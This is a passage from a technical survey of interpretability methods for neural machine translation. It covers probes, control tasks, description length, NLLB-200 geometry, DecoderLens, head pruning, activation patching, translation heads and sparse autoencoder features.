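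Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, found something similar in language models more generally. They trained detectors to find where a hallucination begins, using the internal states of either the model that generated the text or a second model given the same text. Detectors using the second model's states did as well or better, even when that model was smaller. A detector trained on the generating model's states may therefore be detecting oddities in the text rather than the process that led to the error.

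Low source contribution could also be a result of a hallucination rather than its cause. Once a model has written *The staff were*, it can continue with *very friendly* without using the German sentence. Averaging over the whole translation mixes the score for the first wrong word with the scores for the words that follow. To support a causal claim, the source contribution would have to drop at or before the first wrong word.

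Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations with low log-probabilities, used dropout to generate ten alternatives for each, and used COMET-QE to choose the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third. The model could translate most of these sentences correctly after small random changes to its network, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain most of the errors. In a similar experiment, Dale and colleagues chose the alternative with the highest source contribution. This reduced hallucinations about as much as COMET-QE did but left more translations with other errors. Choosing by source contribution would work even if a low value were only a symptom of hallucination rather than a cause.

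*Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) compares how well each layer performs on all test sentences and on those that led to hallucinations. It connects hallucinations with deficient encoder embeddings and vulnerable cross-attention. This comparison finds only associations, and confirming that either part causes hallucinations would require changing it.

To test whether a model had ignored the source, one could keep the output *The staff were very friendly and helpful*, replace the German sentence with others, and compute the probability of the same English words each time. If the probability hardly changed, the model had not depended on that particular German sentence. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that they never measured this, so their labels establish only that the translations were detached from the source in meaning. Even if the test showed that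 the model had ignored the source, it would not explain why the model favoured that English sentence. Part of the answer may lie in the training data, since *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) traces some natural hallucinations to particular kinds of noise in the training corpus.

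## Reading internal representations with classifiers and geometry

Attribution to input words does not show what a translation model has computed by the time it outputs *contract*. The encoder's vector at *Vertrag* is a list of 512 or more unlabelled numbers, so researchers look for statistical relations between such vectors and properties that people can name, such as part of speech, position or meaning. Some train classifiers on the vectors, and others measure distances and directions between them. Both approaches are correlational because they record which properties go with which vectors without changing the model.

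### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether the third layer of an encoder distinguishes nouns from verbs. Training a probe takes five steps:

1. Freeze the translation model, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on sentences in which every word has a part-of-speech label, and save the third-layer vector at each word with the label.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. The simplest kind is linear. For a vector $\mathbf{h}$, it computes $\text{softmax}(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b})$, where $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the only things it learns.
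4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new sentences.
5. Compare this accuracy with baselines, such as the same classifier trained on vectors from an untrained network.

A probe's high accuracy means little without comparison with a baseline. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trained linear probes on ELMo, an older recurrent language model. The probe for the second layer identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy. When untrained recurrent layers replaced ELMo's own, accuracy was still 96.3%, so most of the result came from information already in the word vectors.

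### What probes found in translation models

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) probed recurrent translation models that had two encoder layers. Across five language pairs, part-of-speech accuracy was higher with the first layer than with the word vectors or the second layer. Adding the second layer still improved translation, for example by 1.11 BLEU for a word-based Arabic-to-Hebrew model. They suggested that lower layers represent word structure while higher layers capture more about meaning.

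They also trained models on the same Arabic sentences with English, German or Hebrew translations. The probes did best on the English model and worst on the Hebrew one, although Hebrew, whose word forms resemble those of Arabic, might seem to require the most information about Arabic grammar. A model trained to copy Arabic did so almost perfectly, but its vectors were worse for probing. The amount of grammar a probe can decode is therefore a poor guide to how much the task requires.

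In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) trained Transformers to translate from English into seven languages. Their probe was a small decoder layer that took the frozen encoder's output and produced a sequence of labels. They used it to predict parts of speech, phrase boundaries, names, and semantic tags, which classify words by meaning. The table gives precision in percent for the English-to-German encoder, and the last column shows how often the part-of-speech probe produced the wrong number of labels.

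| Encoder layer | Parts of speech | Phrases | Names | Semantic tags | Wrong length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91.1 | 89.8 | 92.7 | 84.1 | 8.2 |
| Second | 93.1 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 85.3 | 4.6 |
| Third | 93.2 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 92.3 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 84.8 | 8.6 |
| Fifth | 90.9 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 85.9 | 13.7 |
| Sixth | 87.8 | 89.9 | 94.1 | 85.7 | 24.1 |

Raganato and Tiedemann concluded that lower layers encode more syntax and higher layers more semantics. Part-of-speech precision clearly falls in higher layers, but semantic tagging improves by less than two points from the first layer to its peak. Part of the fall may also come from the probe producing the wrong number of tags. Such length errors cannot explain all of it, because the probe for names also made more of them in the sixth layer than in the second and was no less precise.

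The encoder trained on only 206,000 English-Turkish pairs gave much worse results, with at most 68.5% precision for parts of speech. Starting its training from the English-to-German encoder raised BLEU on one test set from 6.9 to 8.7, or to 7.8 when the transferred encoder stayed frozen. This experiment is more informative about translation than the probes, because the new decoder had to translate from the transferred encoder's vectors.

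Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, tracked information through the layers without training a classifier. They collected 1,000 occurrences of a word such as *is*, mixed them with 9,000 occurrences of similar words such as *was*, and checked which vectors were closest together. If the nearest neighbours of *is* are other occurrences of *is*, the layer has preserved the word's identity.

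One study compared a translation encoder with two language models of the same architecture, trained on the same source text. In the model that predicts the next word, information about the current word fell steeply towards the top layers. In the model that fills in masked words, it fell and then recovered in the top layers. The translation encoder lost only a little of this information, presumably because the decoder needs to know which word to translate. The encoder also preserved information about the order of positions through its last layer, and each of its layers changed the vectors less than the one before.

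### Two objections to probing

A probe can succeed because it has learned the task itself. As long as the vectors identify each word, a large enough classifier could memorise that *Vertrag* is a noun, *habe* a verb and so on.

The more serious objection is that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can decode, as with the gender of *Vertrag*. Earlier studies had found linguistic information in translation encoders, but according to *On the Sub-Layer Functionalities of Transformer Decoder* (2020), it was still unclear how much of this information the decoder used.

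Control tasks and description length answer the objection about memorisation. Only a change to the model can answer the objection about use.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorise. In a control task, every word in the vocabulary receives a random label and keeps it in every sentence. *Vertrag* might always be an "adverb" and *gestern* always a "numeral". These labels have no linguistic basis, so the probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

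$$\text{Selectivity}=\text{Acc}_{\text{linguistic}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

The next table gives results in percent for the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learns random labels nearly as well. Shrinking it made it more selective with very little loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

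Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is helped on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. The same could be true of the translation studies, which had no control tasks. If *Vertrag* is easier to recognise from a lower layer, a probe can score better there without the layer representing grammar any better. Belinkov and colleagues saw similar trends with a linear probe, but linear probes can memorise too, as the 71.2% accuracy on the control task shows.

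*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language. The word *love*, for example, can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task, so the probe simply has to memorize it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on a control task, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper suggested otherwise.

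A control is most useful when it matches the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, checks whether its probes rely on position by assigning the same random label to all states at a given position. A similar control would suit translation encoders, where position remains readable up to the last layer.

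### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard it is to learn the labels from the vectors. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of $n_1$ labels without any compression. Both then train the same classifier on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible labels and $B$ blocks, the total length is:

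$$L=n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{j\in\text{block }b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{b}(y_j\mid\mathbf{h}_j)}$$

Here $q_b$ is the probability that the classifier trained on all blocks before block $b$ gives to the right label $y_j$ for the vector $\mathbf{h}_j$. For example, with eight words and four possible labels, each of the first two labels takes 2 bits. If the classifier then gives the right label a probability of 0.5 for each of the next two words, those labels take 1 bit each. If it gives 0.9 for each of the last four, those take 0.15 bits each. The total is 6.6 bits, compared with 16 without learning. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well has a longer code than one that learns quickly, even if both reach the same final accuracy.

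Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a large probe of the kind that had shown low selectivity. Lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for random labels than for real ones, so its selectivity was negative. The real labels still had a much shorter description length, which means they were easier to learn. Description length also changed less than accuracy across ten probe designs.

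The two measures rank the two layers differently for parts of speech. The first layer has the shorter code for real labels, while the second has the higher selectivity. Researchers who say that a property "peaks" in some layer should therefore name the measure they used, especially when the layers differ by a point or less in accuracy.

### Removing the property

Elazar and colleagues (2021) proposed removing a property from the internal representations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a linear probe separates masculine from feminine nouns along a direction $\mathbf{w}$. One can subtract the part of each vector that lies along it:

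$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

If a new probe still finds gender in the remaining directions, the removal has to continue until no linear probe succeeds. The decoder then translates from the edited vectors. If the probability of *contract* stays at 0.80, the model did not need the removed information for this word.

A large drop would be harder to interpret, because the removed directions may also have carried information about case or number, and any damage to the vectors can make a translation worse. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much of the drop comes from damage alone. Removing directions is an intervention, like activation patching and steering, which the next section explains.

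### The geometry of NLLB-200

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) studies whether a multilingual translation model gives words with the same meaning similar vectors in different languages. It examines the twelve-layer encoder of the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200. Mathewson used 101 concepts from the Swadesh list of basic vocabulary, such as *water*, *night* and *eat*, in 135 languages, for a total of 13,635 words.

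He entered each word in two ways, alone and inside the English sentence *I saw a ... near the river*. Either way, he averaged the last layer's vectors over the pieces of the word. He then split each vector into four parts, for concept $c$ and language $\ell$:

$$\mathbf{e}_{c,\ell}=\bar{\mathbf{e}}+\boldsymbol{\mu}_c+\boldsymbol{\lambda}_\ell+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{c,\ell}$$

The vector for the German *Wasser* is thus the average of all vectors, plus a shift shared by all words for water, plus a shift shared by all German words, plus a remainder. The table shows each part's share of the total variance.

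| Part | Word alone | Word in English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Language | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Remainder | 29.6% | 31.8% |

Any such collection of vectors can be split this way, because the remainder absorbs whatever does not fit, so the evidence is the size of the shares. With random vectors, concept and language would each account for about 1%. A remainder of about 30% means that the structure is only roughly additive. The remainder is also partly systematic, because when a language's word for *man* deviates from the additive pattern, its word for *woman* tends to deviate in a similar direction.

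Mathewson also divided the average distance between concepts by the average distance between words for the same concept in different languages. For words alone, the ratio was 1.15, only slightly above the 1.01 he got after shuffling the concept labels. Subtracting each language's shift raised it to 2.46. Subtracting only the overall average raised it to 1.76, so the rest of the increase came from correcting for each language separately. For pairs of languages with different scripts, which share no spellings, the ratio rose to 2.60.

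He used further controls to rule out simpler explanations:

- Similar spelling explained only 1.2% of the differences between concepts in how well they align across languages, in 92 languages with Latin script. Semantic category explained 25.4%, and more after he controlled for word length and the number of tokens.
- Modern loanwords such as *radio* aligned very well, but their spellings overlapped twice as much as those of the basic words. He therefore made a separate comparison with nouns such as *hammer*. Basic nouns aligned better than these, and their smaller number of tokens accounted for the advantage.
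- Concepts that many languages express with one word, such as *bark* and *skin*, had closer vectors (a similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.29 for other pairs). This also held in languages that use two different words.

Words for people and nature aligned best, and pronouns aligned worst. The rank correlation between vector distances and differences in pronunciation was 0.65 for closely related languages and 0.04 for unrelated ones.

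### Where the alignment peaks

Mathewson used 39 of the languages and the English sentence to follow alignment through the encoder. The average similarity between words for the same concept rose from 0.35 in layer 0, the first of twelve, to 0.86 in layer 10, then fell to 0.80 in layer 11.

The last layer spread everything out by nearly the same factor, so the fall there may not be a loss of shared meaning. Distances between words for the same concept grew by 45.5%, and distances between different concepts grew by 47.1%. After the language shifts were subtracted, concepts were slightly easier to separate than before (a ratio of 4.01, up from 3.89). Pronouns and verbs accounted for most of the fall, while nouns such as *rain* and *dog* were most similar in the last layer. Mathewson thinks the encoder is preparing grammatical details for the decoder. But pronouns and verbs do not fit the gap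 in *I saw a ... near the river*, so the odd sentences they produced may have contributed to the fall.

The shared English words also make the vectors more similar, whatever the inserted word means. They raised the average similarity in the final layer from 0.45 to 0.58, after correcting for directions common to all vectors. Using the words alone avoids this problem, but the layer-by-layer results do not include that case.

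Because the test uses single words, the encoder has no context to distinguish the *bark* of a tree from that of a dog, and the test cannot show how the encoder combines meaning with word order, case or agreement. Mathewson recommends repeating the study with parallel sentences in each language. The model also receives a tag that names the source language, which may cause part of the language shift. Entering the same word with a different tag would help to separate the tag's effect from the word's.

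Mathewson's study shows how the encoder arranges words, but it doesn't test whether the decoder relies on that arrangement, because Mathewson never had the model translate anything. If the model uses this additive structure to translate, replacing the German shift with the French one should leave the English translation mostly unchanged, while replacing the concept part of *water* with that of *fire* should change the noun.

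### Reading the encoder through the decoder

*Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers* (2020) used the decoder's own frozen output classifier to predict translated words from the encoder's vectors. Accuracy was already unexpectedly high at the embeddings and improved with every encoder layer. With an untrained encoder, accuracy was 23.66% at both the embeddings and the last layer, so the improvement across layers came from training.

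Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, let the decoder write whole translations from an intermediate layer. Normally, cross-attention reads the encoder's last layer, $n$. DecoderLens gives it layer $i$ instead, after the usual final normalisation $f$:

$$\text{DecoderLens}(\mathbf{x},i)=\text{Dec}\bigl(f(\text{Enc}(\mathbf{x})_i)\bigr)$$

The method needs no labels or further training. It was applied to the same 600-million-parameter NLLB model, using 1,012 sentences translated between English and Italian, French, Dutch, Xhosa and Zulu.

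In one example, the English sentence reports that a man named Siminoff appeared on the shopping television channel QVC in late 2017. Using the first layer's output, the decoder produced fluent French about television and pausing a conversation. Using the fourth layer's, it produced a sentence about a television channel being put up for sale, mistranslating *shopping*. With the fifth layer's output, the translation said that Siminoff appeared on QVC in 2017. It first included the word *shopping* at the seventh layer and "late" 2017 at the eleventh.

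Across the test set, outputs from the first half of the encoder contained many repetitions. Translation quality rose quickly around the middle layers, except for translation into Xhosa and Zulu. For the other languages, intermediate outputs also followed the source word order more closely than human translations did. The Siminoff example was largely correct several layers before the peak in cross-language alignment that Mathewson found, so the decoder does not seem to need maximum alignment.

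Success with this method is better evidence than failure about what the intermediate vectors contain. If the decoder produces *Siminoff* and *QVC*, the vectors must contain that information in a form it can use. When the output is nonsense, the information may still be present in a form the decoder never learned to use, a problem that Langedijk and colleagues call representational drift. Fluent output is not evidence about the encoder, because in their experiments with a small model that solves logic formulas, the decoder produced correctly formatted answers even from random noise.

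NLLB receives the target language through the decoder, so an English sentence produces the same encoder vectors whether the output is French or Zulu. The late improvement for Zulu must therefore come from the decoder, not from slower processing of English in the encoder. Langedijk and colleagues likewise suspect that the decoder handles unfamiliar vectors poorly in languages such as Zulu. In normal use, the decoder reads only the last encoder layer, so even a perfect translation from layer five does not show that the final translation was fixed by that layer.

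## Changing internal components and watching the translation

A probe may detect the gender of *Vertrag* in a vector even if the decoder never uses that information. To find out what a translation model uses, researchers change one of its components, such as an attention head, and check whether the translation changes. The first studies of this kind removed attention heads and overwrote single neurons.

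### Removing attention heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, asked how many of a Transformer's 48 encoder heads (eight in each of six layers) it needs. They first used relevance propagation to find the most important heads, then examined which words these attended to. Some nearly always attended to the word just before or just after. Others attended to grammatically related words. In an English-to-Russian model, one head linked verbs to their objects 78% of the time, compared with 41% for a rule that always assumed the most common distance between the two. In every model, the most important head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

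They then multiplied the output of each head by a gate $g_i$:

$$\text{MultiHead}=\text{Concat}_i(g_i\cdot\text{head}_i)\,\mathbf{W}^O$$

A gate of 1 leaves an attention head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. Voita and colleagues continued to train the encoder with a penalty on open gates, which gradually closed more of them. They froze the decoder's weights so that it could not compensate for the removed heads. On the English-to-Russian WMT data, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. On film subtitles, removing all but four heads lowered it by 0.25.

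Heads with a clear role were removed last. When 17 heads were left, they still covered all the roles. With fewer, some heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. The encoder's weights were changing throughout, so the experiment shows that an encoder can be trained to work without 38 heads, not that the original model made no use of them.

In a further experiment, Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention. Pruning removed encoder heads most readily and cross-attention heads last, especially in the upper decoder layers. More self-attention heads remained in the lower decoder layers. This suggests that the lower layers mostly continue the target text, while the upper ones draw on the source. With 26 of its 144 heads left, the pruned model scored 28.9 BLEU, compared with 29.6 for the full model and 28.4 for a model trained from scratch with the same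 26 heads.

### Overwriting single neurons

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) studied older recurrent models, not Transformers. They expected important neurons to appear in separately trained models too, so they ranked an encoder's 500 neurons by how strongly each correlated with neurons in those models. Setting the top 50 to zero lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for the bottom 50.

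They also tried to control the translation. For each property, such as tense, they found the encoder neurons that best predicted it in the translated word. They then set these neurons to a new value, calculated from their average activations for past and present verbs, and let the decoder translate. A tagger and an alignment tool checked whether the translated word had changed as intended. The results are for English to Spanish:

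| Intended change | Neurons changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

In the translation of *The committee supported the efforts of the authorities*, the Spanish verb changed from *apoyó* ("supported") to *apoyaba* ("was supporting") and then to *apoya* ("supports"). BLEU fell by about 2 points at the best setting for tense.

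The success rates measure control over one property, not the neuron's influence. When Bau and colleagues tried to turn present into past, only 8% of the words stayed in the present, but 42% ended up in neither tense, so changing the neuron affected tense more often than it produced the past. A success could also be a bad translation. At the strongest settings, *The interested parties* became *Gran útil* ("great useful"), which is singular, as intended, but makes no sense.

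Bau and colleagues suspect that number and gender were harder to change because they are spread over more neurons. Gender may also have been harder partly because most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the model has to use a different noun to change it. For example, the feminine *partes* ("parties" to a matter) became *partidos*, which usually means political parties.

### Activation patching

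Setting a head to zero removes everything it carried, so the damage doesn't reveal which information mattered. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces a component's activation with one from a run on a slightly different input. With the running example, it works like this:

1. In the clean run, the model reads *Ich habe den Vertrag gestern unterschrieben* with the prefix *I signed the*. The researcher saves the activations of all components.
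2. In the corrupted run, *Brief* ("letter") replaces *Vertrag*, and the model now prefers *letter*.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the sentence with *Brief* again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with the saved one from the clean run.
4. The researcher measures how far the output has moved back towards *contract*, then repeats the patched run for the next component.

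Let $M$ be the model's raw score for *contract* minus its raw score for *letter*. The share of the effect that the patch restores is:

$$R=\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $M$ is 5 in the clean run, −5 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the patch restores 6/10, or 60%, of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend this kind of score over probabilities, partly because probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the same formula to study how language models count letters.

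A high score may not be very informative when the component is large. For example, restoring all the encoder's final vectors would give a score of 100%, because the decoder gets information about the German sentence only from those vectors.

The corrupted input determines what patching can find. *Vertrag* and *Brief* are both masculine and singular, so swapping them can't reveal a head that carries gender or number. Some researchers corrupt the input with random noise instead of another word. Zhang and Nanda found that noise made the middle layers look two to five times as important as swapping words did in the language model GPT-2 XL. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings and recommend swapping words.

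Patching can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one shows whether a component is sufficient to restore the output, while the reverse shows whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Suppose two heads both carry the meaning of *Vertrag* to the decoder and either is enough. Restoring either head in the corrupted run brings back *contract*, so both look important, but corrupting only one in the clean run changes nothing, so neither does. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed.

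### Which output token to measure

For *Vertrag* and *Brief*, the difference appears at the fourth English word. Both runs should predict much the same words before that, and once *contract* is in the prefix, both will probably continue with *yesterday*. With whole sentences and less obvious contrasts, the difference could appear at any output token, and measuring at the wrong one would make every component look unimportant.

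Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, choose the token automatically. They go through a human translation $\mathbf{y}$, giving the model the same correct prefix after the clean prompt $c$ and after the corrupted prompt $\tilde{c}$. They then pick the position at which the two predicted distributions differ most, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$i^{*}=\arg\max_i\; D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(\cdot\mid c,\mathbf{y}_{<i})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid\tilde{c},\mathbf{y}_{<i})\bigr)$$

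In one model with 4 billion parameters, measuring at the first token, the third or a random one gave similar top attention heads. The choice of token made more difference in smaller models.

### Heads for the language and heads for the meaning

*Translation Heads* separates translation into writing in the right language and preserving the meaning of the source. The clean prompt consists of five sentences with their translations, followed by a new source sentence. It contains no instruction, so the model has to work out the task from the examples. There are two ways of corrupting it:

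- To find heads that identify the target language, the researchers replace the example translations with correct translations into other languages.
- To find heads that preserve meaning, they replace the example translations with unrelated sentences in the right language.

For each head, they inserted its average activation over many clean prompts into the corrupted run and measured how much the log-probability of the correct token rose. They tested base models from the Gemma-3, Llama and Qwen-3 families, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, on translation in both directions between English and ten other languages.

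In each direction, only five to ten heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same across directions. Lasnier and colleagues call the two groups language heads and translation heads. When they took the top 5% of heads for each group, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both groups was 0.13. The groups are mostly separate, but each shares about 23% of its heads with the other, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

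The researchers then tested whether these heads could start a translation without any examples. They averaged each head's output over clean prompts and added this average, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state at every generated token. The prompt contained only the source sentence. Steering 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads made a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model translate about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. Steering only one group produced poor translations.

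In the opposite test, the model received an instruction to translate, and the researchers set the outputs of selected heads to zero. The effect depended on the direction:

| Heads removed | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of language heads | Quality collapses and the model mixes several languages in one sentence | Output stays in English and quality declines gradually |
| 1% of translation heads | Quality declines gradually, with copied source text and bad translations | Output stays in English and quality drops sharply |

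Removing random heads did much less damage. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the large share of English in the training data. The model writes in English by default, so it needs the language heads mainly to write in other languages.

The model could also combine the language vector for one translation direction with the meaning vector from another and translate about equally well, except when Wolof was involved. When the researchers converted the language vectors into words, the one for French gave tokens such as *French* and *Québec*, and the one for Swahili gave *Tanzania* and *Kenya*. The meaning vectors gave a mixture of unrelated words in many scripts.

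These results are good evidence about how a language model detects that it should translate, and into which language, but they provide much less evidence about how it translates a particular word. A meaning vector is an average over many sentences, so it can't contain the meaning of *Vertrag*, and the rest of the model still has to turn *Vertrag* into *contract*. Consistent with this, none of the heads that Liu and colleagues (2026) found to link each output word to its source word were among the translation heads of the same model. The two methods test for different things, so a head missing from one list may still matter for translation.

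### A feature that starts the translation

An attention head may do several jobs, and a single neuron may respond to unrelated things. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, therefore studied smaller units, which they obtained with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For an internal vector $\mathbf{h}$:

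$$\mathbf{a}=\text{JumpReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}^{\top}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad\hat{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation computes the feature activations $\mathbf{a}$, and JumpReLU sets those below a threshold to zero. The second approximately reconstructs the original vector. Wu and colleagues used autoencoders that Google had already trained for Gemma-2-2B-IT, a 2-billion-parameter model that can follow instructions. These autoencoders turn each vector of 2,304 numbers into 16,384 features.

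To find features related to starting a translation, the researchers ran the model on 98 sentence pairs and kept the features that were active in at least 60% of them. They checked three places in the prompt: the end of the source sentence, the name of the target language and the last token. This gave 1,004 candidates. They set each one to a high value, recorded how the rebuilt vector changed, and kept the 45 features whose changes pointed in nearly the same direction.

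This last filter can show that different features push the model in the same direction, but not that a feature plays the same role in every sentence. The decoder equation is linear, so changing feature $j$ moves $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ along column $j$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ whatever the sentence.

The interventions are better evidence. Setting the selected features in layer 25 to zero raised the rate of hallucinations in English-to-Chinese translation by 48 percentage points, while features that failed the filter had little effect. Doubling one feature in layer 12 reduced hallucinations, including in three languages that had played no part in finding it:

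| Translation into | Hallucinations before | Hallucinations after | COMET before | COMET after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.2% | 10.4% | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| Japanese | 30.8% | 17.9% | 44.8 | 47.6 |
| Russian | 29.5% | 16.4% | 54.4 | 55.6 |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 29.5% | 40.5 | 42.0 |

COMET measures translation quality, and higher scores are better. Wu and colleagues defined hallucination more broadly than the studies of detached translations, also counting output in the wrong language, untranslated text and refusals. They used another language model as the judge. In their examples, the unmodified model replied to the source sentence as if in conversation, or continued it, and strengthening the feature made it translate instead.

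The feature also made the model more likely to open with a phrase such as *Translation:*. For Arabic, the share of outputs that opened this way rose from 46% to 77%. Wu and colleagues think the phrase commits the model to the task. If so, forcing the model to begin with *Translation:* without changing the feature should reduce hallucinations about as much. If it didn't, the feature must do more than produce the phrase.

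Changing features during every translation is too slow for everyday use, so Wu and colleagues used them to choose training data. From 100,000 English-Chinese pairs, they selected good translations whose source sentences activated the features least, on the theory that the model had trouble recognising these as translation tasks. Each cell in the table gives the COMET score, then the hallucination rate:

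| Model and number of pairs | Before training | Random pairs | Best translations | Good translations, low activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 20,000 | 73.6, 19.2% | 82.5, 3.6% | 83.3, 2.1% | 83.4, 0.9% |
| Llama 1B, 20,000 | 57.6, 32.2% | 75.9, 4.6% | 76.4, 4.2% | 77.9, 2.4% |
| Gemma 9B, 50,000 | 79.5, 12.5% | 85.4, 4.2% | 84.2, 5.0% | 86.5, 0.6% |
| Llama 8B, 50,000 | 80.6, 10.0% | 86.2, 0.2% | 86.7, 0.1% | 86.3, 0.3% |

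The two small models used their own features, and the two large ones used those of the small Gemma. Most of the improvement came from training on any translations at all. Selecting by activation reduced hallucinations further in three of the four models, but gave no advantage for the large Llama. Even where selection helped, it is only indirect evidence about the mechanism, because low activation could be a sign that a sentence is difficult without causing the difficulty.

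### Would encoder-decoder models have the same parts?

Both recent studies are about language models, which have to infer from the prompt that they should translate. The English-to-Russian models that Voita and colleagues pruned only translate, so they do not need a feature that starts the task. A multilingual encoder-decoder model such as NLLB-200 receives the target language as a tag and might have heads that pass this tag on, much like the language heads, but neither study looked for them. Since the Gemma features did not help with a Llama model, they may not exist in a different architecture.

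The method carries over easily. One could patch each cross-attention head in an encoder-decoder model, using the *Vertrag* and *Brief* sentences, to find which heads pass information about the noun to the decoder.

### Backup components

Even a well-run intervention leaves open how the model normally produces its output, partly because other components may compensate when a researcher removes one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer in a language model is removed, another layer compensates. This happens even in models trained without dropout, so they didn't learn it from having parts switched off during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for many single attention heads in later layers, though the compensation was incomplete.

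According to Heimersheim and Nanda, backup components can make up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a head normally adds 3 points to the score of *contract*, removing it might then lower the score by only 0.9 points. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a head was unimportant. Backups may be one reason translation from English declined only gradually when Lasnier and colleagues removed translation heads.

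### Patches that open an unused path

A change can also have a large effect through a part of the network that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values and then into an output:

$$\mathbf{h}=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3$$

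The output always equals $x$ and comes entirely from $h_3$. The value $h_1$ changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The value $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

Running the network on $x=1$ gives $\mathbf{h}=(1,0,1)$. If we then patch in the activation from $x=5$, but only along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, the vector becomes $(3,2,1)$ and the output is $2\cdot2+1=5$. We would expect this output if the direction stored the number, but the network never uses the direction that way. The output changes because the patch transfers part of the difference in $h_1$ to $h_2$, which activates $h_2$.

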